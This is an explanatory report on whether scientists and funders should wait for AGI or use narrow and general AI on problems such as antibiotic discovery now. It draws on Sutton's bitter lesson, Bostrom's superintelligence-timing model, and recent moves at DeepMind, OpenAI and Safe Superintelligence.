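# Waiting for AGI to solve scientific problems, or using narrower AI for science now

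## What waiting for AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the cognitive work that people can do. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders expect AI to transform science within years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine will fit into 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted "the discovery of all of physics". MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) includes both forecasts and describes its own position as "cautiously ambivalent".

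If forecasts like these are even roughly right, scientists who spend years and money on a hard problem with today's AI may see a far better tool arrive before they finish. Some people conclude that it makes sense to build AGI first and leave such problems to it. Others think it is a mistake to delay benefits for a machine whose arrival date nobody knows, and some doubt that science needs AGI at all.

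### The kinds of AI in question

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kind of cognitive tests that people take. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, by which he means the mind at its best. He suggests, as one test, training a system only on material from no later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

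The difference between these two definitions matters because a system could score 100% on the first and still be an ordinary scientist, though perhaps a very fast one. Very few well-educated adults would have discovered general relativity. Somebody who expects AGI to solve problems that human scientists have failed to solve is presumably waiting for something closer to Hassabis's definition. Some researchers would reject both definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make it a poor standard for AGI.

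Narrow AI, or specialised AI, is built and trained for one scientific task or family of tasks. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Systems like this suit some problems much better than others. Hassabis looks for problems with an enormous space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the structure of that space, and a clear measure of success. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to put the system to use.

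A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learns from broad data and can do many tasks. It may fall well short of AGI and still contribute to science. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". According to the news site daily.dev, it was a general-purpose reasoning model.

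An AI agent is a general-purpose model that can carry out many steps by itself using software and other tools. *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (Lubroth, 2026), an interview with DeepMind's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, describes an agent called Co-Scientist that took 48 hours to rediscover a mechanism by which bacteria transfer genes. A laboratory had spent more than ten years working out the mechanism and had not yet published it. However, the laboratory already knew that the question was worth asking. Kohli expects that once AI does more of the solving, the pace of research will depend on choosing problems and stating them clearly.

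These categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies AlphaFold 3, which handles many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Most scientists would probably still call it specialised, as the rest of this report does.

In 2026, a scientist who does not want to wait for AGI can use a narrow model, a general one, or an agent that operates both. Kohli describes his unit's early work as specialised models and its newer work as general agents that speed up research as a whole. The two also work together. Quartz (2026) reported that Google's new bundle of research tools lets an agent draw on more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database. All of these options will probably be better next year, which complicates the idea of waiting more than AGI does.

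### Shelving, diverting and discounting

Suppose a foundation is deciding, in 2026, whether to pay for an AI-assisted search for a new antibiotic. Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* (2026) describes scientists who combine AI with physics-based simulation to design peptides (short chains of the units that make up proteins) that kill drug-resistant bacteria. The sums in this field are modest. CARB-X (2026), which funds the development of treatments for resistant infections, announced in November that the Novo Nordisk Foundation had committed US$60 million to it over four years. In December, CARB-X awarded US$1.4 million to one company, Blacksmith Medicines, for work on a treatment for drug-resistant diarrhoeal infections. Neither announcement is specifically about AI, but they give an idea of the budget such a foundation might have.

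A board member who says the foundation should wait for AGI could mean at least three different things, and the arguments for one don't apply to the others.

The board might **shelve** the problem, which means turning down the application and leaving the search for the antibiotic until AGI exists. If the search would have produced a drug before AGI did, patients go without it for the years in between. Shelving saves the grant money and any effort that AGI would have made unnecessary.

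Scientists shelve problems, often with good reason. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind essay for people who set science policy and budgets, notes that a problem may suit AI in principle but have to be "stored for later" because the inputs are missing. Hassabis had talked about protein folding with a friend as a student, many years before AlphaFold. Waiting for missing inputs is milder than shelving a problem until AGI, because a team that lacks data knows what it is waiting for and can often collect it. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over three or four decades, so it was a success both for people who had stored the problem and for people who had kept working on it.

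The board might instead **divert** the antibiotic project's money, people or computing power to building AGI. Diverting, unlike shelving, is justified only if the resources bring AGI forward by enough to make up for what the antibiotic project would have given. Our foundation has no realistic chance of achieving that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's whole four-year commitment would not pay for one.

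A few people can make a large difference to either kind of project. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has moved to work on AI coding, and daily.dev lists the move among signs that Google is shifting from specialised tools towards general agents. One person's move is weak evidence of a company policy. Still, an antibiotic funder would probably notice any diversion towards AGI only through a shortage of machine learning specialists to hire.

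Or the board might **discount** the project, counting the work as worth less because a better system may soon overtake it. Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, gives the clearest statement of this. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, warned an audience of scientists that they might work extremely hard for two years on something they could have done in three days, had they waited two years to start. His rule is that a project should take less time than AI takes to improve substantially. Where it would take longer, his slides advise, "it's better to wait, and use a newer foundation model". (A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that others can build on.)

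Discounting can matter even to someone who thinks AGI is fifty years off, because an ordinary successor to today's models could also overtake the project. The size of the discount depends on how much of the work a better model could redo quickly. In an antibiotic search, a model two generations from now may well design better candidate molecules in an afternoon, but it would still need measurements of what real molecules do to real bacteria, and somebody has to make those.

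A board that took discounting seriously might therefore still fund the search, but spend less on training a bespoke model and more on data. Bactobio (2026), for example, is building a dataset with the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute that links bacterial genes to the molecules they produce, so that AI can look for new antimicrobials. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's advice better than shelving the search does. In his slides, he lists data among the products of research that can become more valuable as AI gets stronger, and "AI for science" is first on his list of project areas he likes.

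### Who has to choose

AI laboratories are unusual in that their own decisions partly determine when AGI arrives. If DeepMind moved a hundred of its best researchers from biology to general models, AGI might come a little sooner, but the company would lose their work on biology. So far it has done both kinds of work. Kohli told Lubroth that his unit takes on a problem only if the field agrees that a solution would be transformative, is bound to come, and is more than five to ten years away. The unit must also believe it can solve the problem in half or a third of the time the field expects. It has started about two such projects a year. In effect, DeepMind has decided against waiting for AGI, at least on problems that meet these criteria.

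A disease charity can't change when AGI arrives, so diversion isn't an option, and it only has to decide whether to shelve projects or discount them. Its concerns also differ slightly from those of a laboratory or a scientist. If AGI finds the antibiotic first, the charity's patients still get an antibiotic, and the charity loses only the money it might have spent elsewhere. If the charity shelves the project and AGI is late, the loss falls on the patients.

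Governments are somewhere between the two. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Those two governments could plausibly speed up or slow down AGI. Most others are closer to the charity's position, although they control public laboratories, research budgets and the rules for approving drugs, which will matter whenever a good molecule is found, whether by people or by AI.

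In his slides, Sohl-Dickstein supposes that the reader has two to five years left to contribute intellectually to the world. If so, a slow, open-ended project is a bad bet for an individual scientist's career, a consequence he calls "horrifying" but probably true. Such a project isn't necessarily a bad bet for a funder, who can spread money over many projects and doesn't need any one of them to establish a scientist's reputation.

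### Three positions, and what divides them

The first position is to build AGI first. Its supporters see AGI as the way to solve most other problems, an idea that goes back to DeepMind's founding plan, and they tend to see separate projects on separate diseases as a distraction. In the strong form of this position, they would divert resources from these projects to AGI. In a weaker form, they would only place less value on specialised systems, because they expect general systems to soon do whatever the specialised ones do now.

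The second is to deliver benefits now. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Melissa Du asks why one should not "just wait for the LLMs to figure it out" (LLMs are large language models). She answers that a model that reasons well still needs other models to predict how cells or materials behave, and that those need laboratories and data that take years to build. A reader on Latent Space, which published the essay, suggested that AI companies may expect all this to become trivial once their language models are strong enough. Du replied that better reasoning does not shorten those lead times. In *Introductory Notes*, James Manyika (2026) writes that people often talk about AI's help to science as something to look forward to, and so overlook what it already does for health care, weather forecasting and food security. People in this camp need not oppose AGI, and both Manyika and Hassabis work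 for a company that is trying to build it.

The third position is that narrow AI can supply most of what people want from AGI, so science could do without AGI. Some of its support comes from worries about safety. Manyika reports that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell both favour systems that explain and answer questions over systems that pursue goals in the world. Their preference only partly supports the position, because a system that could answer any scientific question would hardly be narrow.

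These positions rest partly on values, such as how much weight to give to patients who are ill today, but much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about when AGI will come. Sohl-Dickstein put the consensus in San Francisco's AI circles at just a few years, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites him as an example of long timelines. Because these dates vary so widely, it also matters how long a project takes to produce results, and whether its benefits would arrive early enough to make it worthwhile. People also disagree about whether specialised AI has a good enough record that waiting would mean losing substantial benefits, and whether general models will make specialised ones obsolete or keep using them as tools.

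The remaining disagreement is over how much of science would stay slow even with AGI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) already treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. This may matter more to the antibiotic funder than the date of AGI. Even if an AGI proposed an excellent molecule on its first day, somebody would still have to make it, test it in people and get it approved. The longer that took, the longer patients would have a drug from a search that began in 2026 before the AGI's drug arrived.

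## The case for building AGI first and treating narrow projects as a distraction

In 2010 Demis Hassabis took a business plan for DeepMind to the few venture capitalists in Britain. The plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), that the investors were confused but the founders "really meant it". He meant that DeepMind would build AGI and then use it, above all, to answer the big open questions of science and medicine.

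Hassabis put the steps in that order because he saw more interesting questions than anyone could tackle in a lifetime, and a better tool would help with all of them. Learning to predict protein structures solves one problem, but a team that built a machine as capable as the best scientists could use it on proteins, fusion and Alzheimer's disease at the same time, running as many copies as it had computers for. If that machine is a few years away, a ten-year project on one disease looks like a poor use of a good researcher's time.

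Leaders of the other big laboratories have similar hopes. Sam Altman, in his forecast for physics, and Dario Amodei, in his for biology, both assume a machine of this kind. Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase the mathematician Olle Haggstrom quotes in *Full speed ahead!* with some alarm. With such a machine, researchers would presumably not need to build a separate system for each disease.

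To argue that people should stop other work until AGI arrives, a supporter of building AGI first has to add that general methods will overtake methods designed for a single problem, and that narrow projects use people and computers that AGI needs. The argument is stronger if even a small delay to AGI would do a lot of harm.

### The bitter lesson

The usual support for the claim about general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This always helps in the short term, and they enjoy doing it, but later their progress levels off and a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes them.

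His first example is chess, where most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. They were dismayed in 1997 when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, except that the winning program also learned by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants who used detailed knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to others who used statistics and more computation. Researchers in computer vision eventually abandoned their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

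Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding what they know. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computing power becomes available, and search and learning are the methods that can use it. He accepts that people could in principle pursue both approaches, but in practice, he writes, "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other."

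The essay's argument appeals to people who see narrow AI as a distraction, because a team that spends three years building the rules of chemistry into a model for one class of drug looks a lot like the chess researchers of the early 1990s. The essay also supports Sohl-Dickstein's warning about projects that take longer to finish than AI takes to improve.

Sutton's essay, however, compares ways of building a system, which is a separate matter from whether the system is narrow or general. One of its best examples is Deep Blue, a very narrow system that beat Kasparov but could only play chess. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he had been more impressed by Kasparov, who could match the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car. AlphaFold is a harder case. Hassabis calls it a "specialized hybrid system", but it learned about protein structures from data, as Sutton recommends.

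The bitter lesson is therefore a strong argument against scientific software that consists mostly of hand-written rules. It is an argument against systems like AlphaFold only if a model trained on all kinds of data is also better at proteins than one trained on proteins, and that has to be tested in each field. In Sutton's examples, researchers also mainly lacked computing power. A Go program can generate millions of games by playing itself, but an antibiotic search needs laboratory measurements as well as computing power.

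### Scarce people and computers

Some good evidence supports the claim about scarcity. In 2023 Google merged its two AI research units, Google Brain and DeepMind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, writes that the company needed to pool the enormous computing power that models like Gemini require. If Google could not comfortably supply two research units, smaller companies presumably face a worse shortage.

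Ilya Sutskever has described how side projects take resources from research. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, was closer to its richer rivals than it looked. He said those rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many lines of work. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers work on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

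In the same conversation, though, Sutskever gave a reason to doubt that a lack of computing power is holding AGI back. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used no more than 64. Sutskever thinks the field now has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". If he is right, closing a protein project to free its processors would do little for AGI. Moving the project's most inventive researcher to AGI might do more, if that person also has good ideas about general intelligence.

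### What a year's delay would cost

Even a small speed-up might be very valuable if enough depends on AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most careful attempt to quantify this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when humanity should launch superintelligence if doing so might kill everyone. The paper mentions narrow AI only in passing, but it is an excellent account of what people who want AGI first think is lost by waiting.

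Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. On this view, developing superintelligence is like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

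(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Since few people would choose between now and never, Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work shrinks it. A launch after t years then gives an expected remaining life of

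E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom finds the t that makes the total largest. These are some of his results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where safety progress of 10% a year means that each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk:

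| Safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | launch now | wait 8.1 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | wait 6.8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

In the middle row, if the risk is 5%, a year of safety work lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population dies in the same year, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, the first year of work lowers it by five percentage points, and waiting is worthwhile for 9.4 years, until the yearly reduction in risk no longer outweighs the deaths. By then, on Bostrom's formulas, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

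Other assumptions change these figures moderately. With the same 50% risk and 10% progress, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, and rises to 8.4 if people also value each extra year less the more years they already have.

Bostrom's paper comes closest to the case for building AGI first where it separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would and then pause for some months or a few years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

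### How much rests on the medicine

Bostrom's 97% threshold depends almost entirely on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the threshold would drop to 33%. The timing results also depend on life expectancy. With 60 years in his formula instead of 1,400, the best wait for the case of 50% risk and 10% progress rises from 9.4 to 19.5 years. So anyone who uses the paper to argue for haste needs to believe that AGI will more or less defeat ageing, not just produce better drugs for the main diseases.

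Bostrom also assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. This seems odd given his remark that systems just short of AGI would be unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Adding a ten-year lag to his formula moves the best launch date by only about a month, because the lag would follow the launch whenever it happened and the reward would still exceed a thousand years. But with that lag, a patient with five years to live would die before the cure whatever the launch date, so their best hope is a treatment that someone is already developing.

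Haggstrom objects to the whole exercise, complaining that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations. He notes that in 2003 he argued that, on a view that counts possible future people, very long delays could be right if they reduced the risk of extinction.

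The argument also has a problem within the person-affecting view. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his first model implies that it would be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something most people care about.

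Even if we accept the model, it gives a reason to want AGI soon but doesn't show that closing an antibiotic project would bring AGI closer. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

### Does narrow work slow AGI down?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a clear example of a company organised to avoid distraction. Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024, in an interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*, that the company "is special in that its first product will be the safe superintelligence" and that it would do nothing else until then. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product" and "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". These are commercial distractions, and SSI does not seem to have been worried about narrow scientific projects such as AlphaFold.

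By late 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the daily competition between companies. But he said that AGI might take a long time, and that there was a lot of value in having the best AI out in the world, where people could see what it does instead of only reading about it. He said SSI would release its system gradually even on the direct route, and that he now put more weight on deploying AI in steps and in advance.

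It is too early to say whether avoiding distraction has made SSI any faster. According to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), the company had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, 29 months after it began. SSI still attracts investors, and in July NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in the company and supplying new hardware that will increase its computing power tenfold.

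OpenAI already had many projects running when Fidji Simo, its head of AGI deployment, told staff in March 2026 that the company would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. The same month, OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, its app for making AI videos. Quartz says it did so to cut costs and redirect computing power, and cites a report that Sora had been using about $1 million of computing a day.

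Next, the company moved to split its separate science group, OpenAI for Science, among its other research teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. Kevin Weil, who ran the group, said on 17 April that he was leaving, as did the head of Sora, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was folding the group's work directly into the teams responsible for models, products and infrastructure. Weil, whose statement appears in WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, wrote that the group was "being decentralized into other research teams". The group's main product, a workspace for scientists called Prism, had come out only in January. OpenAI moved the Prism team to Codex, its coding agent, and planned to build Prism's features into it. Someone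 who thinks narrow science is a distraction could take these changes as a sign that OpenAI agrees, though that isn't how the company explained them.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may well have decided that scientists would get more from a better general model than from a division of their own, which is a fairly plausible view of how best to do science. The month after Weil left, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models disproved Erdős's conjecture, although mathematics requires no laboratory and is probably the science where a general model needs the least help.

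But the episode is poor evidence that narrow scientific work slows AGI. OpenAI for Science was building tools on top of general models, so it wasn't narrow in the way AlphaFold is. WIRED put its Prism product team at roughly ten people, which is unlikely to have held up AGI at a company worth $852 billion. Sora used more resources, but it was a video app, not a scientific project. The company also had commercial reasons to cut back, since it was considering a stock market listing and turning towards business customers and coding tools. Simo's side quests may therefore have been distractions from revenue more than from AGI.

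Bill Peebles argued as he left his job as head of Sora that research like his needs to be insulated from a company's main product priorities. Sutskever says much the same about research on superintelligence. If both are right, a company that cuts side projects to concentrate on its best-selling products could end up doing less of the research that leads to AGI.

### The argument from safety

Other people who expect AGI within years object to narrow projects for a different reason. They think people who are good at machine learning should be making AGI safe instead of building antibiotic models, whether or not those models slow AGI down. In their view, a new antibiotic is worth little if unsafe AGI kills everyone, and worth less than it seems if a safe AGI would soon have designed a better one. SSI calls building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time".

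Bostrom's model supports this argument more than it supports speed. If the initial risk is again 50%, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. The risk at launch also drops, from about 19% to about 3% on his formulas, and expected remaining life rises by about a third. Good safety research would give people the benefits of AGI earlier and with less danger, and few other uses of a machine learning career could do both. But nobody knows how to raise the rate of safety progress fivefold, or whether a few hundred more researchers would make much difference.

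People who want speed and people who want safety can agree that a talented researcher should leave the antibiotic project, but their reasons conflict. If narrow projects do delay AGI by absorbing talent, someone worried about safety might welcome the delay. SSI tries to satisfy both groups with a plan to advance its systems' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so a researcher who joined it for the sake of safety would probably also speed up AGI.

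Narrow medical AI can even help with safety, by reducing the number of people who would die while AGI is delayed. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most people alive today would live to see it. Fewer people would die during those 50 years of safety research than would die in a ten-year wait now. He thinks specialised AI could in principle supply such a breakthrough, though he finds this more plausible if AGI is decades away. The effect is also smaller for people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best pause would be only moderately longer even if the death rate fell to the level he expects after AGI.

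So a researcher who takes Bostrom's numbers seriously can justify working either on safety or on ageing, since treating ageing would make a delay to AGI more bearable. Working on ageing looks sensible mainly if she thinks AGI is a long way off. A new antibiotic would have much less effect than a treatment for ageing on how long to wait before building AGI, so its developers would have to justify it by the patients it would save.

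### Science as a route to AGI

Some people inside the AI companies deny that anyone has to choose between building AGI and working on narrower problems. Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind argued in *Real-world challenges for AGI* (2021) that work on problems such as climate change would "also advance the science of AGI itself". He gave two examples. DeepMind and Britain's Met Office had built a system that uses 20 minutes of radar data to predict heavy rain over the next 90 minutes. With the Swiss Plasma Center, DeepMind had trained a controller to hold the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor in different shapes. Kavukcuoglu expected progress on these problems to carry over to AGI, which would need to be good at both prediction and control.

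His examples mostly show general AI research helping science, as Hassabis's plan said it would, rather than the reverse. The weather system used generative models that researchers had developed for images and video, and the plasma controller used reinforcement learning algorithms first developed for robotics. It is harder to find a step towards AGI that came from rain forecasting. Language models changed the field soon afterwards. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the effectiveness of transformers on text was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years for him, and that chatbots then turned AI into a commercial race. Still, hard scientific problems can show researchers where their general methods fail, which is useful even when the solution comes from elsewhere.

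A newer form of the reply concerns companies such as Periodic Labs and Lila, which combine AI with laboratory science. Sceptics ask why anyone who expected AGI soon would start such a slow business. Defenders answer that an AI able to do all of science would be an AGI, because science is so broad, and that doing real-world experiments is one of the last skills an AGI will need to learn. They add that once AGI exists, it will need laboratories it can run.

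The point about laboratories seems to me the most convincing of these, because it holds whether or not the companies contribute anything to AI itself. An AGI that arrived in 2030 would still need robots, instruments and samples, and starting on them in 2026 would save some time. The claims about skills apply better to general agents that plan and run experiments than to a model that does one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures very well but isn't a step towards a machine that can do other kinds of work.

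### Shifting resources or simply waiting

Hassabis, whose plan gave this position its slogan, did not follow it in strict order. DeepMind started AlphaFold in 2016, when AGI was still far off, as soon as his team got home from Seoul, where AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wants there to be 20 AlphaFolds. At Stanford he said that ideally the world would have built AGI more slowly, in a shared research centre like the physics laboratory CERN. AGI might then have come ten years later, he said, but people "wouldn't need to wait for that to get the societal benefits", because researchers would have split off specialised systems along the way to cure diseases.

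It is hard to find anyone who defends idle waiting. Sutskever wants his company to do only one thing, but he doesn't ask biologists to stop their work. Bostrom wants the world to move quickly towards AGI. Sohl-Dickstein comes closest when he advises scientists to put off a project that a newer model could do faster, but he expects them to do something else in the meantime. All three are arguing about where effort should go. The phrase "wait for AGI" is also a little misleading when the people using it are working hard to build AGI.

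The argument is therefore strongest for a fairly small group, the people who could do important work on AGI but are doing something narrower. When they build a protein model, it takes time away from AGI, and if Bostrom is right about ageing, that loss could be large. The argument is much weaker for a microbiologist or a disease charity, whose choices hardly affect when AGI arrives. Still, the money for one antibiotic grant could pay for a few safety researchers for a year or two, so a board that finds these arguments persuasive should at least compare the two options.

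## The case for delivering scientific benefits now because AGI's date is uncertain

A microbiologist or a disease charity can't do much to bring AGI closer, but they still have to decide what to do until it comes. Those who want benefits now start from the uncertainty about when it will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, that some heads of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. By contrast, the median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

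People continue to suffer from scientific problems that remain unsolved. Today's AI can solve some of these problems, or at least speed up the work on them. Waiting for AGI to solve them all therefore works well only if AGI comes soon, and nobody can promise that it will.

Suppose our foundation's antibiotic would reach patients in 2036, ten years after the search began, which is about average for a new drug. If AGI arrives in 2030 and designs an equally good drug that reaches patients six years later, the foundation could have kept its money. If AGI arrives in 2045 and its drug also takes six years, shelving the search leaves patients without treatment for 15 extra years. The foundation doesn't know when AGI will arrive, but wasting the grant would probably be a smaller loss than delaying treatment that long.

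People who argue this way usually have more than one reason in mind, and the reasons don't all depend on the date being uncertain.

### Hedging, duty and lead times

One reason to deliver benefits now is hedging. A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive shouldn't stake everything on one date. This reason depends on uncertainty, since there would be nothing to hedge if everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2029. Hedging also requires fairly little, because a funder can do it by keeping a few projects going, and it justifies putting some money into AGI or AI safety as much as it justifies funding work on antibiotics.

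Another reason is a duty to people alive now. A drug that appears in 2040, however good, won't help somebody who catches a resistant infection in 2027. In an interview with Cleo Abram for her series Huge Conversations, Hassabis gave the example of malaria, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which affect hundreds of millions of people, mostly in poorer countries, but offer drug companies little profit. Non-profit groups working on these diseases can now look up the protein structures they need in AlphaFold's database and go straight to searching for drugs.

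This duty applies even if the date of AGI is certain, unless AGI is imminent. But it doesn't always favour narrow projects. If Bostrom is right that AGI could more or less end ageing, people alive today have more to lose from a delay in AGI than from the lack of a new antibiotic. The duty is a good reason not to shelve the antibiotic search, but it doesn't mean that a researcher who could really speed up AGI should work on antibiotics instead.

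The third reason is that some of the work takes years, no matter how clever the people or machines doing it are. Melissa Du distinguishes "scientists", language models that read and reason, from "simulators", models that learn from data how some part of the physical world behaves. Reasoning is very useful in much of physics because the theory is compact. A physicist can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. But a typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, with between 130,000 and 650,000 types of interaction between them, and a single one of these details may determine whether the cell becomes cancerous. Biologists can't summarize all this in a few quantities, so a model has to learn it from measurements.

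Du points out that even the best-known simulators relied on earlier work. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, learned from the output of 50 years of physics-based forecasting. Somebody has to build a similar stock of data for cells. Du told a reader on Latent Space that treating such simulators as something that will follow from AGI "adds years to the timeline".

If a dataset takes six years to collect and AGI arrives in 2030, a team that starts in 2026 has the data in 2032. Waiting for AGI would delay the data until 2036, a loss of four years even if everyone knew the arrival date. The loss is smaller if AGI can collect data faster, perhaps by running more robots or choosing better experiments, and Du accepts that language models may greatly speed up the building of simulators. Still, AGI would have to cut the collection time from six years to two for a team that waited to finish by 2032.

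A more serious weakness is that in biology, as Du herself writes, "we don't even know what the right data to collect looks like". Pushmeet Kohli made a similar point to Lubroth. A protein measured in Asia is much the same as one measured in Europe, but cells can behave quite differently, and existing cell data are very noisy. He wants researchers to work out what kind of data a cell model needs, and how much. Until they do, a six-year programme could easily collect the wrong data, and a better reasoner might have known what to measure. The argument from lead times is therefore much stronger for measurements with a known use, such as which molecules kill which bacteria, than for attempts to simulate a whole cell.

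### How DeepMind chooses its problems

Kohli's four conditions for taking on a problem show what kind of narrow project can make sense inside a company that expects AGI soon. The field must believe that a solution would be transformative, that it is inevitable (which rules out problems that may be impossible), and that it is more than five to ten years away. Kohli's team must also believe it can find one in half or a third of that time.

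The condition about dates excludes problems that are nearly solved, because if other scientists will have the answer in two years anyway, DeepMind adds very little by getting there first. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes the targets as "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose removal would open up a great deal of later research.

Protein folding meets the conditions well. A protein's shape strongly affects what it does, and finding one structure in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so biologists had no doubt that a solution would be valuable. It must have been less obvious that the problem could be solved, because decades of attempts to predict structures by computer had failed. But the field had a clear measure of success, a public archive of known structures, and a regular contest, CASP, that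 showed how close each method came. After 50 years of work, probably few people expected a solution soon.

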